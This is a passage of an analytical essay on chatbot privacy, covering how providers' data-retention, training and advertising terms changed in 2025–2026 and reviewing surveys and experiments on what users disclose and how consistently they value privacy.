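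Several providers ask users not to type anything confidential. Microsoft asks people not to enter information, such as their health status, that they wouldn't want the company to use for the purposes it lists. It also offers Copilot Health, a feature that personalizes answers using people's medical records, data from their wearable devices and their conversations about their health.

Customers who use these services through an employer usually get better terms. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data from training by default, and Microsoft excludes people who sign in with an organization's account. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting what programmers send through its API within 30 days, with some exceptions. If the bus company has a business account, the questions the driver asks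 there about the holiday rota may have more protection than the questions she asks about her eyesight on her personal account.

These documents are evidence only of what the companies have promised. A company's admission that its staff read chats is easier to believe than an assurance that they don't, because a false admission gains the company little and a false assurance could win it customers. Breaking a published promise is also risky in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that don't follow their own privacy notices. King and colleagues count three companies that the commission forced to delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it. None of the three was a large developer of language models, and a regulator can only punish a breach that somebody discovers. Technical proof that a provider keeps its terms would be better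 evidence than its admissions or the risk of punishment.

### A decision made under the old terms

A promise that a provider keeps perfectly today can still be gone next year. When the driver presses enter, she has that night's terms to go by, and the chat may stay on the server for much longer than they last. Write c for the chance that the terms later change in a way that covers chats already stored, p₀ for the chance of harm under the old terms and p₁ for the chance of harm under the new ones. The probability she needs for the rule B > pL is then

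p = (1 − c) × p₀ + c × p₁.

In the earlier example, the answer is worth $60 and the possible loss is $30,000. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 under the current terms (p₀) and 1 in 1,000 under the new ones (p₁), and the chance that the terms change (c) is one half. Then her overall chance of harm (p) is 0.00055, and her expected loss is $16.50 instead of the $3 she would calculate from the current terms. She should still type, because the answer is worth more than that. Even if she were certain that the terms would change, her expected loss would be only $30. Knowing about the new terms in advance should have stopped her only if they raised the chance of harm above 1 in 500.

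Once she has her answer, the $60 is hers whatever happens, so a change in terms adds risk without offering her anything new for the old chat. She can't go back and refuse. She can only delete the chat and hope the deletion is complete.

### Anthropic starts asking for chats

In early 2025, someone choosing a chatbot partly for its privacy terms had a reason to pick Anthropic's Claude. King and colleagues record that Anthropic then trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly opted in.

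In August 2025, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. New users would choose whether to allow training when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up window and have until October 8 to decide, after which they couldn't keep using the service without choosing. Anthropic would keep chats for five years if users allowed training, and for the existing 30 days if they refused.

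The pop-up made it easier to agree to training than to refuse. *Anthropic users face a new choice*, a news report, describes a prominent black "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller print below, a much smaller switch for training that was already set to "On". Someone who pressed the big button to get back to work would have agreed to training without necessarily noticing. Under the privacy calculus, this would correctly count as a disclosure with no change in perceived risk, even though they had agreed to training.

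Anthropic's stated reasons were that users' chats would help it detect scams and abuse, flag fewer harmless conversations, and make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It also said it would automatically filter or obscure sensitive data, that it does not sell users' data, and that it would not use deleted conversations in future training.

The change mainly raised p for chats that people had not yet written. The new terms did not cover old chats unless the user resumed them. But if the driver returned to her old conversation to add that her fingers were better, the new terms would apply to it. She would gain very little from the extra message, and everything she had already written about her symptoms might be used for training.

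The longer storage period may matter more than the training. Five years is about 61 times as long as 30 days. If the chance of theft were 1 in 10,000 in any 30-day period, it would be

1 − 0.9999⁶¹ ≈ 0.6%

over five years. This figure is probably too high as an estimate of harm, because Anthropic now specifies that it keeps the training copy in de-identified form, so a thief would have more trouble connecting it with her. The same document, in its July 2026 version, mentions 30 days only as the time it takes to erase a chat that the user has deleted. It may describe the old practice in different words, or users who refuse training may no longer have a fixed limit on chats they keep. They can't tell which from the two texts.

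Organizations that pay for stricter terms can lose them too. Some business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or outputs. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required them to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable class of models. The company explained that it can detect some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, only by comparing many prompts. It promised that staff could read the stored text only through a controlled process, with a log that reviewers could not alter. These customers could refuse and keep their old terms for other models, so the change lowered the benefit B of staying private rather than raising the risk of anything they had already sent.

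### A court order reaches deleted chats

A court imposed the next change, and OpenAI fought it. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and in May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The newspaper wanted the logs as possible evidence that people were using ChatGPT to obtain its articles.

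OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. It told users that it stored the logs separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were developers with a zero-retention agreement. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, except for certain accounts that the news publishers had flagged, but the logs OpenAI had already saved remained available for the case. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

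OpenAI's deletion terms have an exception for chats that it must keep "for security or legal reasons", so a careful reader could have known beforehand that a court might intervene. But someone who deleted a chat about her divorce in June 2025 would probably not have foreseen that a newspaper copyright lawsuit could cause it to be kept. She had no connection with the case, and her chat was probably useless to both sides.

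The order raised her chance of harm by preserving the chat, and it took away deletion, the only precaution she still had after disclosing. The increase in risk may have been small, because access was restricted and identifying details were removed from the sample, but it would have arisen no matter how honest OpenAI was about deleting chats.

### Chats begin to shape advertising

On October 1, 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In Meta's (2025) example, someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. Roytburg (2025) reported that the change also covered conversations through the company's Ray-Ban Display smart glasses.

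Meta began notifying people on October 7, and the change took effect on December 16, so users had about ten weeks to adjust what they typed. The company presented chats as another signal for recommendations, alongside the posts and pages it had long used. It said that it does not use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics and several other topics to show ads, and that it excludes WhatsApp chats unless the user has linked that account to others. It directed people who disliked the change to its general ad and feed settings. It is not clear from the announcement whether Meta would use conversations from before December 16.

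This also affects people who never use Meta AI. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, an outside record of the changed policy, notes that Facebook also records what others tell Meta AI about a user. If the driver describes her mother's illness to Meta AI, her mother can't use her own settings to stop Facebook from recording it.

OpenAI followed on February 9, 2026, with a test of ads for adults in the United States on its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and earlier interactions with ads. When the test began, almost all of a user's past chats predated it. Someone who had asked for help with a budget in 2025 could have known that OpenAI stored the chat, but ChatGPT had no ads then for it to influence.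 By August 2026 the company had launched ads in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan.

OpenAI's reason is that ads pay for free access. It says that they don't affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can stop the company from drawing on past chats, and ads can't appear near conversations about personal health. This is a promise about where ads appear, while Meta's promise is about which topics it uses to select them. The difference could matter to the driver. An ad for driving glasses beside a recipe would satisfy a rule about placement, even if her chat about blurred vision had helped to select it. (Nothing in OpenAI's documents shows that this happens.)

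A report of total clicks doesn't identify anyone, but users sometimes reveal who they are after clicking an ad. If a lender aims an ad at people discussing debt, anyone who clicks it and fills in the lender's form gives the lender their name and a fair reason to guess what the conversation was about. For most chats, the harm from advertising will be tiny. This harm adds a pⱼLⱼ term to the right-hand side of the calculus. The term was missing when the user decided because the practice did not exist yet.

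Unusually, OpenAI also lets users on the Free plan turn off ads entirely without paying, in exchange for fewer messages a day and fewer features. This is a real privacy calculus because users can see what they gain and what they give up, but it concerns only ads. Their chats remain on OpenAI's servers either way.

Google states that it does not use Gemini chats for ads and that it will say so clearly if that changes. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic wrote in its summary of the July 2026 policy that Claude "remains ad-free". Users can rely on these statements more safely for how a chat is used today than for how the same chat will be used in three years.

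### Shared links and uploaded files

ChatGPT users could send a conversation to a friend as a web link. In 2025, some discovered that strangers could find these conversations through Google. King and colleagues describe how OpenAI had put shared chats on the web for search engines to index, then removed the feature after public criticism.

The users had more information here than in the other cases. They created the links themselves, and the sharing window had a box to tick to make the chat discoverable, with a note about web searches underneath. But a person who wants to show a conversation to one friend may tick the box without thinking about who else might find it. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared Nova chats for search engines to index, with the user's name removed.

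Search indexing changed the calculation much more than most risks from training do, because strangers can find an indexed chat through a simple search. The chat is then much more likely to be read, and the harm depends on who finds it and whether the text identifies the writer. Removing the feature stopped the exposure from growing but could not undo it for chats that people had already read.

Microsoft made a less visible change to how it uses uploaded files. In late 2025, it told Copilot users that it did not train its Copilot models on files they uploaded, regardless of their privacy settings. By August 2026, its list of training data included "the images or files you upload", and users had to opt out of training to keep their files out. Microsoft says it first takes steps to remove identifying details from files, for example by blurring faces in images.

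The earlier version of the opt-out covered a user's "past, present, and future conversations", but the later one mentions only future conversations. Suppose the driver uploaded her blood test in December 2025 and left the training setting alone because the first promise held regardless of it. Her best guess about u was zero when she decided, and she had good evidence for it. The later text doesn't distinguish between files from before and after the change, so she can't tell whether her blood test is now available for training, or whether opting out today would protect it.

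### How often terms change

A newspaper has little reason to report that a provider deleted someone's chat on schedule. Reported cases therefore come disproportionately from changes and failures that alarmed people, and we can't calculate a probability from them because the total number of cases is unknown. Windows Report's *GitHub Copilot Will Learn From Your Prompts and Code* describes another service, a coding assistant, whose provider decided to enrol individual users in training by default. Adding this case doesn't make the list more representative. The selection can also hide problems, because a practice that no one outside the provider has discovered can't be reported.

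The six companies that King and colleagues studied are a somewhat better sample, because the researchers chose them before most of these changes. Between May 2025 and August 2026, at least four of the six extended their use of consumer chats or files: Anthropic and Microsoft for training, and Meta and OpenAI for advertising. Google's main storage periods stayed the same. King and colleagues found in 2025 that Google kept chats for 18 months by default and reviewed chats for three years, and both periods appear in the May 2026 and October 2026 versions of its notice.

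Four of the six providers changed their terms within about fifteen months, which suggests that users should expect terms to change while their chats are stored. The sample is very small, and the companies are hardly independent, since they compete for the same users and want the same kind of data. But there is even less evidence that today's terms will last.

A change affects the driver's old chat only if it applies to past chats. Anthropic's applied to an old chat only if the user resumed it, while OpenAI's applied unless she switched off the use of past chats. It is unclear whether Meta's and Microsoft's applied. Counting only these changes, c would be between one in six and three in six, and with the same invented values for p₀ and p₁, her expected loss would be between $7.50 and $16.50. Her answer is worth $60, which is more than either amount. The weakest part of this estimate is p₁,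 the chance that the new use harms her, because neither the providers' terms nor the reported cases give a figure for it.

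## What AI users say and do

The privacy calculus predicts disclosure from the risk that users perceive, so researchers usually study it by surveying users about their perceptions. Fewer studies look at what people type. Users seem more cautious in surveys than in chats, and it is not obvious which better reflects what they want.

### A survey of 1,034 chatbot users

Niu and Mazhar (2026), in *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI*, asked 1,034 people in China how willing they were to give personal information to chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao. They extended the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people take up new tools, and included trust and privacy concern, as Dinev and Hart's model does. They also added perceived autonomy, the belief that the chatbot can plan and carry out tasks without help, and perceived empathy, the belief that it understands,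 values and responds to the user.

Respondents rated statements about each construct from 1 to 5. The standardised path coefficients were as follows:

| Construct | Link with trust | Link with privacy concern | Direct link with willingness to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy | +0.504 | −0.335 | +0.143 |
| Perceived autonomy | +0.215 | −0.322 | +0.160 |
| Trust | | | +0.095 |
| Privacy concern | | | −0.541 |

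Privacy concern has by far the strongest direct link with willingness. All else being equal, someone one standard deviation more worried than average would score about half a point lower on the five-point willingness scale. Worry seems to hold these people back, as the privacy calculus predicts.

The wording of the questions makes this result less impressive. One of the five statements about concern was that the respondent often thinks twice before giving a chatbot personal information, which is nearly a statement about disclosure. Three of the four statements about trust were about whether the chatbot and its answers are believable, credible or accurate. A person can trust a chatbot to answer factual questions correctly without trusting its provider with their blood test results, which may be why trust is so weakly linked to willingness once the model accounts for concern.

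The survey shows that people who worry more say they would disclose less, but not whether they weigh benefits against risks. Three of the four statements about willingness to disclose also mentioned a benefit, such as personalized services, and the survey didn't measure benefits separately.

The respondents were roughly representative of China by region, but 84% were in their twenties or thirties and 90% had at least a bachelor's degree.

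### Warm answers and data handling

Empathy is the most interesting part of the survey, because none of the statements about it mention data. Its total link with willingness is the direct path plus the paths through trust and concern:

0.143 + (0.504 × 0.095) + (−0.335 × −0.541) ≈ 0.37

Almost half of this comes from the last term. People who feel that a chatbot understands them worry less about what its provider does with their information, and people who worry less are more willing to share it.

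A chatbot's warmth is very poor evidence about its provider's data practices, because the people who decide how long to store a chat are not the ones answering. Two companies could run the same freely downloadable model, and it would be equally kind to the driver about her mother on both services, even if one company deleted her chat that night and the other kept it for ten years. Niu and Mazhar suggest that users take empathetic answers as a sign of goodwill and ethical data handling. That inference has some merit when a person is answering, since a nurse who listens carefully may also be less likely to gossip.

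In the decision rule, a chatbot's warmth can lower the driver's own estimate of the risk, p′, without lowering p, the risk her evidence supports. Suppose the chatbot sounds caring, and so her estimate of the chance of losing her job falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If losing the job would cost her $30,000, the expected loss she perceives falls from $300 to $30. An answer worth $60 to her now seems worth the risk, although she has learned nothing about the provider.

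Other surveys have had similar results. *Anthropomorphism, dependency, and trust in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the privacy calculus, found that people who perceived AI as more human-like trusted it more, partly because they worried less about privacy. Among people who depended more on AI, trust was linked more strongly to perceived human-likeness and less strongly to privacy concern. Needing a service is not a reason to think it trustworthy, so a defender of the calculus could not justify this difference just by saying that dependent users get more benefit from AI.

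Zieglmeier and Kranz (2025), in *Rewiring the Privacy Calculus*, used scenarios about AI health services to study how 302 elderly people responded to "AI reciprocity", the idea that disclosing data brings mutual benefits. Participants who perceived more reciprocity tended to expect greater personal benefits and lower privacy risks. The link with benefits makes sense, but the link with risks is harder to justify, because using a patient's records to help others doesn't make them less likely to be stolen. The framework developed by Dinev, Xu and colleagues includes the same pattern, in which expecting a benefit makes disclosure feel safer. Zieglmeier and Kranz recommend telling people about the collective benefits to encourage use. If this works partly by lowering perceived risk, the provider could get more data without making it any safer.

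Like Dinev and Hart's survey, these studies don't show whether feeling understood by a chatbot leads people to confide in it or the reverse. People who have confided in a chatbot without any trouble may come to feel that it understands them. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a warm or a plain version of the same chatbot and compare what they typed.

### What the questionnaires leave out

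Respondents to Niu and Mazhar's survey reported their beliefs, and nobody compared those beliefs with the providers' conduct. The coefficients would have been the same whether every provider deleted its chats or sold them. The survey therefore can't show whether the worried users worried too much or the relaxed users too little.

Researchers could partly compare perceived risk with actual risk by surveying users of several chatbots whose published terms differ, for instance on storage periods, and checking whether people worry more where the terms are worse. If concern instead followed brand and tone of voice, that would be good evidence that perceived risk does not track even the visible part of the actual risk. Niu and Mazhar's analysis pools users of different chatbots.

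The survey also covered only people who already used AI. It left out people who had weighed the benefits against the risks and decided not to use AI, although they may have followed the privacy calculus more closely than anyone in the sample. Surveys of users can therefore underestimate how much privacy worries affect behaviour.

Whether a study finds a link between the costs of disclosure and disclosure itself may also depend on whether it measures both on the same dimension of privacy. Peng and colleagues checked this in 119 privacy calculus studies published between 2018 and 2023. A study would have a mismatch if, for example, it asked people how much they worried about companies using their data and then measured how much they told their friends. Of the studies that found no significant link, 66% had a mismatch, compared with 32% of those that found one.

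In terms of odds, a mismatch was about four times as likely in the studies without a significant result:

(66 ÷ 34) ÷ (32 ÷ 68) ≈ 4.1

Mismatched measures probably explain some of the apparent failures of the privacy calculus. But 34% of the studies without a significant result had matching measures. The comparison also doesn't prove that mismatches cause null results, since researchers who match their questions carefully may also recruit larger samples.

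An older review, *Explaining the privacy paradox* (Gerber, Gerber and Volkamer, 2018), is more favourable to the privacy calculus, finding strong evidence for it in standardised effect sizes from earlier studies. Some of those studies measured what people intended to do, and others measured what they did. Intentions are easier to predict than behaviour, because someone who has just ticked "very concerned" can answer the next question to match.

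### Emails, search history and health questions

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered chats more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls. The researchers then asked whether they would give a chatbot access to more of their data in return for a better service. Users answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral.

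| Data the chatbot would get | In return for more personalized answers | In return for a subscription worth $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

On average, respondents rejected every trade except the one involving their chat history. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their personal finances and 27% their mental health. Since 82% considered chats sensitive, at least 29% of the sample must have held that view and also discussed health, so the gap between what people say and do can't come entirely from two separate groups.

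These answers can be reconciled, although they look like a privacy paradox. Giving an AI access to an email account exposes years of messages, many of them written by other people, and the user gets only somewhat more personal answers in return. Someone who asks about a rash reveals one fact of their choosing and gets advice about it. A user who shares data only when the benefit exceeds the expected loss (B > pL) could sensibly refuse email access and still ask about the rash.

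People who consider chats more sensitive than emails would still rather share their chats. This fits the calculus, because p is only the extra chance of harm, and the chatbot's provider already has the chats, while the emails would be new to it. Many of the 72% of respondents who had free accounts also probably value the subscription in the $200 offer at far less than its price.

The health figure is also hard to interpret because "health or wellness advice" covers both multiple sclerosis and how many push-ups to do. Tran and colleagues added the questions about trades after registering their study plan, so these results are more exploratory than the rest.

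Broad questions about concern also make the gap look larger. On average, the same respondents gave 88.7 to the statement that privacy is important, but 63.6 to the statement that they had privacy concerns about their conversations with ChatGPT.

Each respondent also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in the recipient, its location, its purpose, the type of conversation, whether the user had consented, whether the chats were anonymous and whether personal details had been removed. Only the last three had a detectable effect. On a 100-point scale of appropriateness, scenarios in which the user did not know about the data collection scored about 4 points lower than those in which the user had agreed in advance. Leaving in personal details lowered the score by 2 points, and not anonymizing the chats lowered it by a little over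 1.

Whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company made almost no difference. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, on which Tran and colleagues based the scenarios, one would expect a large difference. People may object to any sharing of their chats, as the low average score of 37.6 suggests, or they may have stopped noticing the recipient by the twentieth scenario. The safeguards that did matter to them are mostly ones they could not check for themselves.

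Stated attitudes can also be tested by how well they predict individual answers. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave language models information about 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including that of Tran and colleagues, and had the models predict how each person answered questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 37.1% of the time with no information about the person, 38.6% with their privacy attitudes (a gain of about 1.5 percentage points) and 39.3% with their past experience of AI.

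Telling the models to reason with the privacy calculus made no clear difference. With both attitudes and experience, Gemini 3 Flash went from 40.27% to 40.28%. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the models had no information about how much benefit or risk each person saw in the particular case, and so could not weigh one against the other.

### What people type

Chat logs record what people disclosed, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memory or honesty. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal details in real chatbot conversations, even when users wanted help with tasks such as translation and code editing. According to Tran and colleagues, studies of public chat collections have found email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations. The creators of one collection, ShareGPT, withdrew it because it contained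 social security numbers and other identifying details.

Chat logs don't record what users decided to leave out or what they believed would happen to their chats. If the driver deletes her employer's name before pressing enter, the log contains only a chat about numb fingers. Public collections also include only chats that somehow became public, and the people who wrote them may be less guarded than most users.

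Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, avoided part of this problem by watching people work. They gave ten computer science students a simulated ChatGPT and tasks such as summarizing emails and searching contracts. The documents contained names, addresses, social security numbers and other personal details. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers did not tell them the study was about privacy.

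In the first session, eight students showed no sign of thinking about protecting the information. Of the other two, one left out some details at first but later stopped bothering, and the other hardly used the chatbot. Nobody opened the settings for memory or training.

A few days later, the students did similar tasks with a privacy panel on the screen. When they tried to send certain kinds of personal details, the panel listed the details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them less specific. It also had shortcuts to the training and memory settings. This time, three students anonymized everything the panel flagged, five anonymized some of it and two sent it all unchanged. Five used at least one of the settings.

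With the panel open, many of the students reasoned roughly as the privacy calculus describes. Eight considered whether the chatbot needed a detail for the task. One kept names in because the summaries would be useless without them. Another went back to a car lease and removed the dates of birth after seeing that they didn't matter. One student stopped anonymizing after he had opted out of training and turned off the chatbot's memory. He reasoned that the company would lose a lot of money if it trained on the data anyway. He couldn't check whether it did, so he estimated p from the company's incentives.

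The privacy calculus describes the second session fairly well but the first hardly at all. The students had learned little about the provider between sessions, but the panel now showed them the sensitive details and made it easier to remove them. One student said that he wouldn't normally have anonymized anything but that clicking a button was easy enough.

The panel caught six kinds of personal detail, and it may also have narrowed students' attention to those by making other kinds seem safe. Four students noticed or suspected sensitive information that it had not flagged, such as a bank account number, and did nothing about it.

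The sample was tiny, and because the panel always came in the second session, some of the change could have come from practice. The personal details were also made up. The researchers encouraged the students to treat them as real, but people are probably more careful with their own social security numbers.

Still, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the first session very well. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that the same ten students had answered a survey at least a week earlier. All ten wrote that they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out, and seven were worried or unsure about what happens to data after they send it. Yet most of them didn't think about the risk or about leaving information out while they were trying to finish a task.

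One student's survey answer suggests why. She contrasted ChatGPT with Google, where targeted advertisements remind people that the company uses their data. ChatGPT gave her no such feedback, so it didn't feel as though her data was being used for anything in particular. For her, being unable to see a data practice made it easier to forget. This is the opposite of the caution that Moloney and Poti found in people who noticed ambiguity, and both can be true if users often don't notice it. (OpenAI's advertisements may since have given some users the reminder that she lacked.)

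### What users believe about memory

Users often misjudge what a chatbot stores, and not always in the same direction. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly about ChatGPT's memory feature.

Some participants thought that memory lasted only until the end of a conversation. Others thought that the chatbot added what they said to its training data, and that it might appear in answers to strangers. A third group had roughly the right idea, that the system picks out and summarizes facts. Many admitted that they didn't know how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

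The first belief makes p′ too low, and someone who holds it may tell the chatbot things they would rather it forgot. The second can make p′ too high, at least for the memory feature itself. These errors might partly cancel out when averaged over all participants, so a survey could show a reasonable mean level of concern even if very few participants had the facts right.

Zhang and colleagues describe their participants as constantly weighing benefits against risks. Participants liked not having to repeat themselves, and some wanted a chatbot that knew them like a friend. They also feared profiling and leaks. Several withheld their identity numbers, bank details or unpublished research, and one rejected the memory feature altogether. But the interviewers had asked about advantages, disadvantages and privacy concerns, which invites people to sound as if they weigh benefits against risks. The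 students in the task study sounded much less as if they did so when nobody had raised the subject.

For *When Competitive Advantage Wins*, Hussain, Ho and Anis (2026) interviewed 18 university students. They found that most knew AI tools collected their data, but this rarely led them to stop using the tools. The students took small precautions, such as leaving out sensitive information.

### Calculation, ignorance or resignation

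Barth and de Jong (2017), in *The privacy paradox*, found 35 theories in 32 papers to explain the gap between people's privacy concerns and what they disclose. They sorted the theories into two groups. In one, people weigh the risks against the benefits. In the other, they judge the risk negligible or don't assess it at all.

Digital resignation, which Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), fits neither group well. A resigned person wants to control what companies know about her but feels unable to. She sees the risk and dislikes the bargain, but she discloses anyway because she doubts that holding back would help. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling.

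It is easy to understand why users might become resigned when they can't check what a company does with their data. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed could delete a memory on his screen but doubted that it disappeared from the company's database. If he is right, deleting it is a waste of effort, and he can't find out. Yet full resignation is hard to find in these studies. Some participants removed their bank details, which people don't usually bother to do if they think nothing works. One student in the task study doubted that opting out of training would fully protect her, but she opted out anyway.

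A resigned user may still be calculating. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 5% chance that her employer will learn about her eyesight whatever she does, because companies already know everything, and a 5.1% chance if she types her symptoms. Typing adds 0.1 percentage points, or $30 in expected loss, and the answer is worth $60, so she should type. But if the chance without the chat were actually close to zero, typing would add almost the whole 5.1%, or about $1,530 in expected loss. Her decision depends on what she believes companies already know, which is no easier to check than what this provider will do.

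Her disclosure also means something different from that of a user who is happy with the trade. Both disclosures satisfy the decision rule, but she would choose differently if she thought privacy was still available, and nothing in the chat log would show this difference.

Asking people whether they are concerned can't separate these explanations, because a user who weighs risks against benefits and a user who is resigned can both say yes. Experiments that change one factor at a time would be more informative. The table shows what each explanation predicts. Inattention has its own row because the task study suggests it matters.

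| Main reason for disclosing | A reminder when the user presses send | Accurate information about data practices | A protection the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has weighed the trade with accurate beliefs | Little change | Little change | Uses it if the risk it removes is worth the effort |
| She has mistaken beliefs | Little change | Discloses more or less, depending on the mistake | Ignores it if she thinks she is already safe |
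| She isn't thinking about privacy | Discloses less | Little change unless it comes at the right moment | Ignores it unless something reminds her |
| She has given up | Little change | Little change | Uses it |

The privacy panel combined a reminder with a nearly effortless protection, so its effect can't be credited to either one alone. A better test would give some users only the reminder, some only the protection and some both. It would also record how much benefit and risk each person saw in a particular chat before they typed.

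The top and bottom rows are the hardest to tell apart, because a user who has weighed the trade-off may also welcome some protection. It can help to ask her whether leaving something out would make any difference. A user who accepts the risk to get the answer will say yes, and one who has given up will say no.

Researchers could then offer both of them a chatbot that runs on their own laptop with the internet connection switched off. Choosing it would mean accepting slower and probably worse answers. If people who had said that nothing makes a difference switched to it for their medical questions, their earlier disclosures would look much more like resignation than consent.

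## Experiments on whether privacy choices are consistent

Applying the rule B > pL requires a value for L, the size of the loss. If the driver would pay $5 on Monday to keep her blood test private but sell it for ten cents on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, she has no settled L to put into the rule. Surveys don't detect this kind of inconsistency well, because someone can tick the same box twice and still trade inconsistently. Several researchers have therefore offered people real trades.

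### Choices that go in a circle

Economists look for a settled ranking by checking whether a person's choices contradict each other. Suppose strangers are going to see two of the driver's documents, an eye test and a blood test, and she wants as few viewers as possible for each. The first menu she gets allows any combination that satisfies

eye viewers + 2 × blood viewers = 100,

and the second any combination that satisfies

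2 × eye viewers + blood viewers = 100.

| Menu | What she picks | What she could have picked |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 eye, 10 blood | 10 eye, 45 blood |
| Second | 10 eye, 80 blood | 45 eye, 10 blood |

On the first menu, she chooses "80 eye, 10 blood" over "10 eye, 45 blood". Since "10 eye, 45 blood" is clearly better for her than "10 eye, 80 blood", she must prefer "80 eye, 10 blood" to "10 eye, 80 blood". On the second menu, she chooses "10 eye, 80 blood" over "45 eye, 10 blood", which is clearly better for her than "80 eye, 10 blood". This implies the opposite preference, so no ranking of the options fits both choices.

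The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any circle of this kind, of any length, that includes at least one strict preference. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that choices from straight-line menus pass this test exactly when a single fixed scale of value could have produced them. The scale need not be sensible. For example, someone passes if she always lets nobody see her eye test, whatever that means for the privacy of her blood test.

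### Showing two reports to strangers

Lee and Weber (2025), in *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, used real personal information to test whether people's privacy choices are consistent. According to their *Online Appendix for Revealed Privacy Preferences* (2023), 216 people in Zurich each received a report on their body composition and another on their intelligence score. They then made 20 choices about how many people at the city's two universities might see each report, along with their name, signature and photo. In 16 of the choices, they moved a slider on which fewer viewers for one report meant more for the other.

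Of these participants, 63% never contradicted themselves. This was unlikely to be luck, because someone choosing at random would have a more than 96% chance of breaking the axiom within eight of the choices. Lee and Weber also had 94 people divide possible losses of money between two accounts in the same way, and about 44% of them were perfectly consistent. People who traded privacy against privacy were therefore at least as consistent as people who traded money against money, although some may have passed by following a simple habit, such as always protecting the same report.

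The privacy calculus requires a harder comparison, between privacy and other things. In the next stage, participants saw 40 combinations of viewers, half of them their own earlier choices, and named the lowest payment they would accept for each, up to 40 Swiss francs. The computer then drew one combination and a random offer, and the sale went through at the offered price if the offer was at least as high as the person's minimum. Under these rules, participants did best by answering truthfully, because someone who would sell for 10 francs but says 30 misses an offer of 20.

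A person who has chosen 20 viewers over 60 contradicts that choice if she then asks for 15 francs to accept 20 viewers but only 8 francs to accept 60. Lee and Weber found that many participants made similar reversals. Only a third were consistent in both choosing and pricing, so roughly half of those who could rank privacy levels without contradiction became inconsistent when they set prices. Participants whose choices were already inconsistent lost more money through pricing mistakes. In an earlier summary of the experiment, Lee and Weber (2018) reported that this group wasted 260% more money than the consistent participants, or 3.6 times as much.

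The prices still contained some information, since participants who wanted few viewers asked for more money than those who liked being seen. The choices also matched some behaviour outside the laboratory. Lee and Weber paid participants to answer questions about their social media accounts and other habits, and gave each a one-in-ten chance of having to prove their answers. Those who liked being seen posted more publicly on social networks, but they did not give away noticeably more data in exchange for money or services, for instance through store loyalty cards. Such exchanges are closer than public posting to what a chatbot user does. However, only about twenty participants liked being seen, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

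### Declining to look

Lee and Weber's participants could see exactly what they were trading, whereas *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022) examined what people do when seeing this takes a small effort.

Svirsky recruited people online for a short survey about their health and finances. They could answer anonymously for a bonus of 2 cents or log in with Facebook for a bonus of 52 cents. Logging in would show the researcher their name, profile picture, gender and email address. When the trade-off was clear, 64% turned down the extra 50 cents.

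Another group saw the same two bonuses with the privacy settings hidden. The larger bonus was equally likely to come with anonymity or with the Facebook login. People could find out which with one free click, but 58% didn't. Of the people whose larger bonus required logging in, only 40% ended up keeping their profile private.

This is hard to explain as a calculation. Let v be the value in dollars that someone places on staying anonymous. If she takes the larger bonus without looking, she can expect 0.52 + 0.5v. If she clicks, she can stay anonymous either way and get 52 cents half the time and 2 cents the other half, so she can expect 0.27 + v. The click is worth the difference,

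(0.27 + v) − (0.52 + 0.5v) = 0.5v − 0.25,

which is positive if v is more than 50 cents. That describes everyone who would have refused the plain offer, so about 64% should have clicked, and 42% did. Planning for the worst case doesn't explain it either. The worst that can happen after a click is that she gets 2 cents and keeps her anonymity, which she prefers to 52 cents without it.

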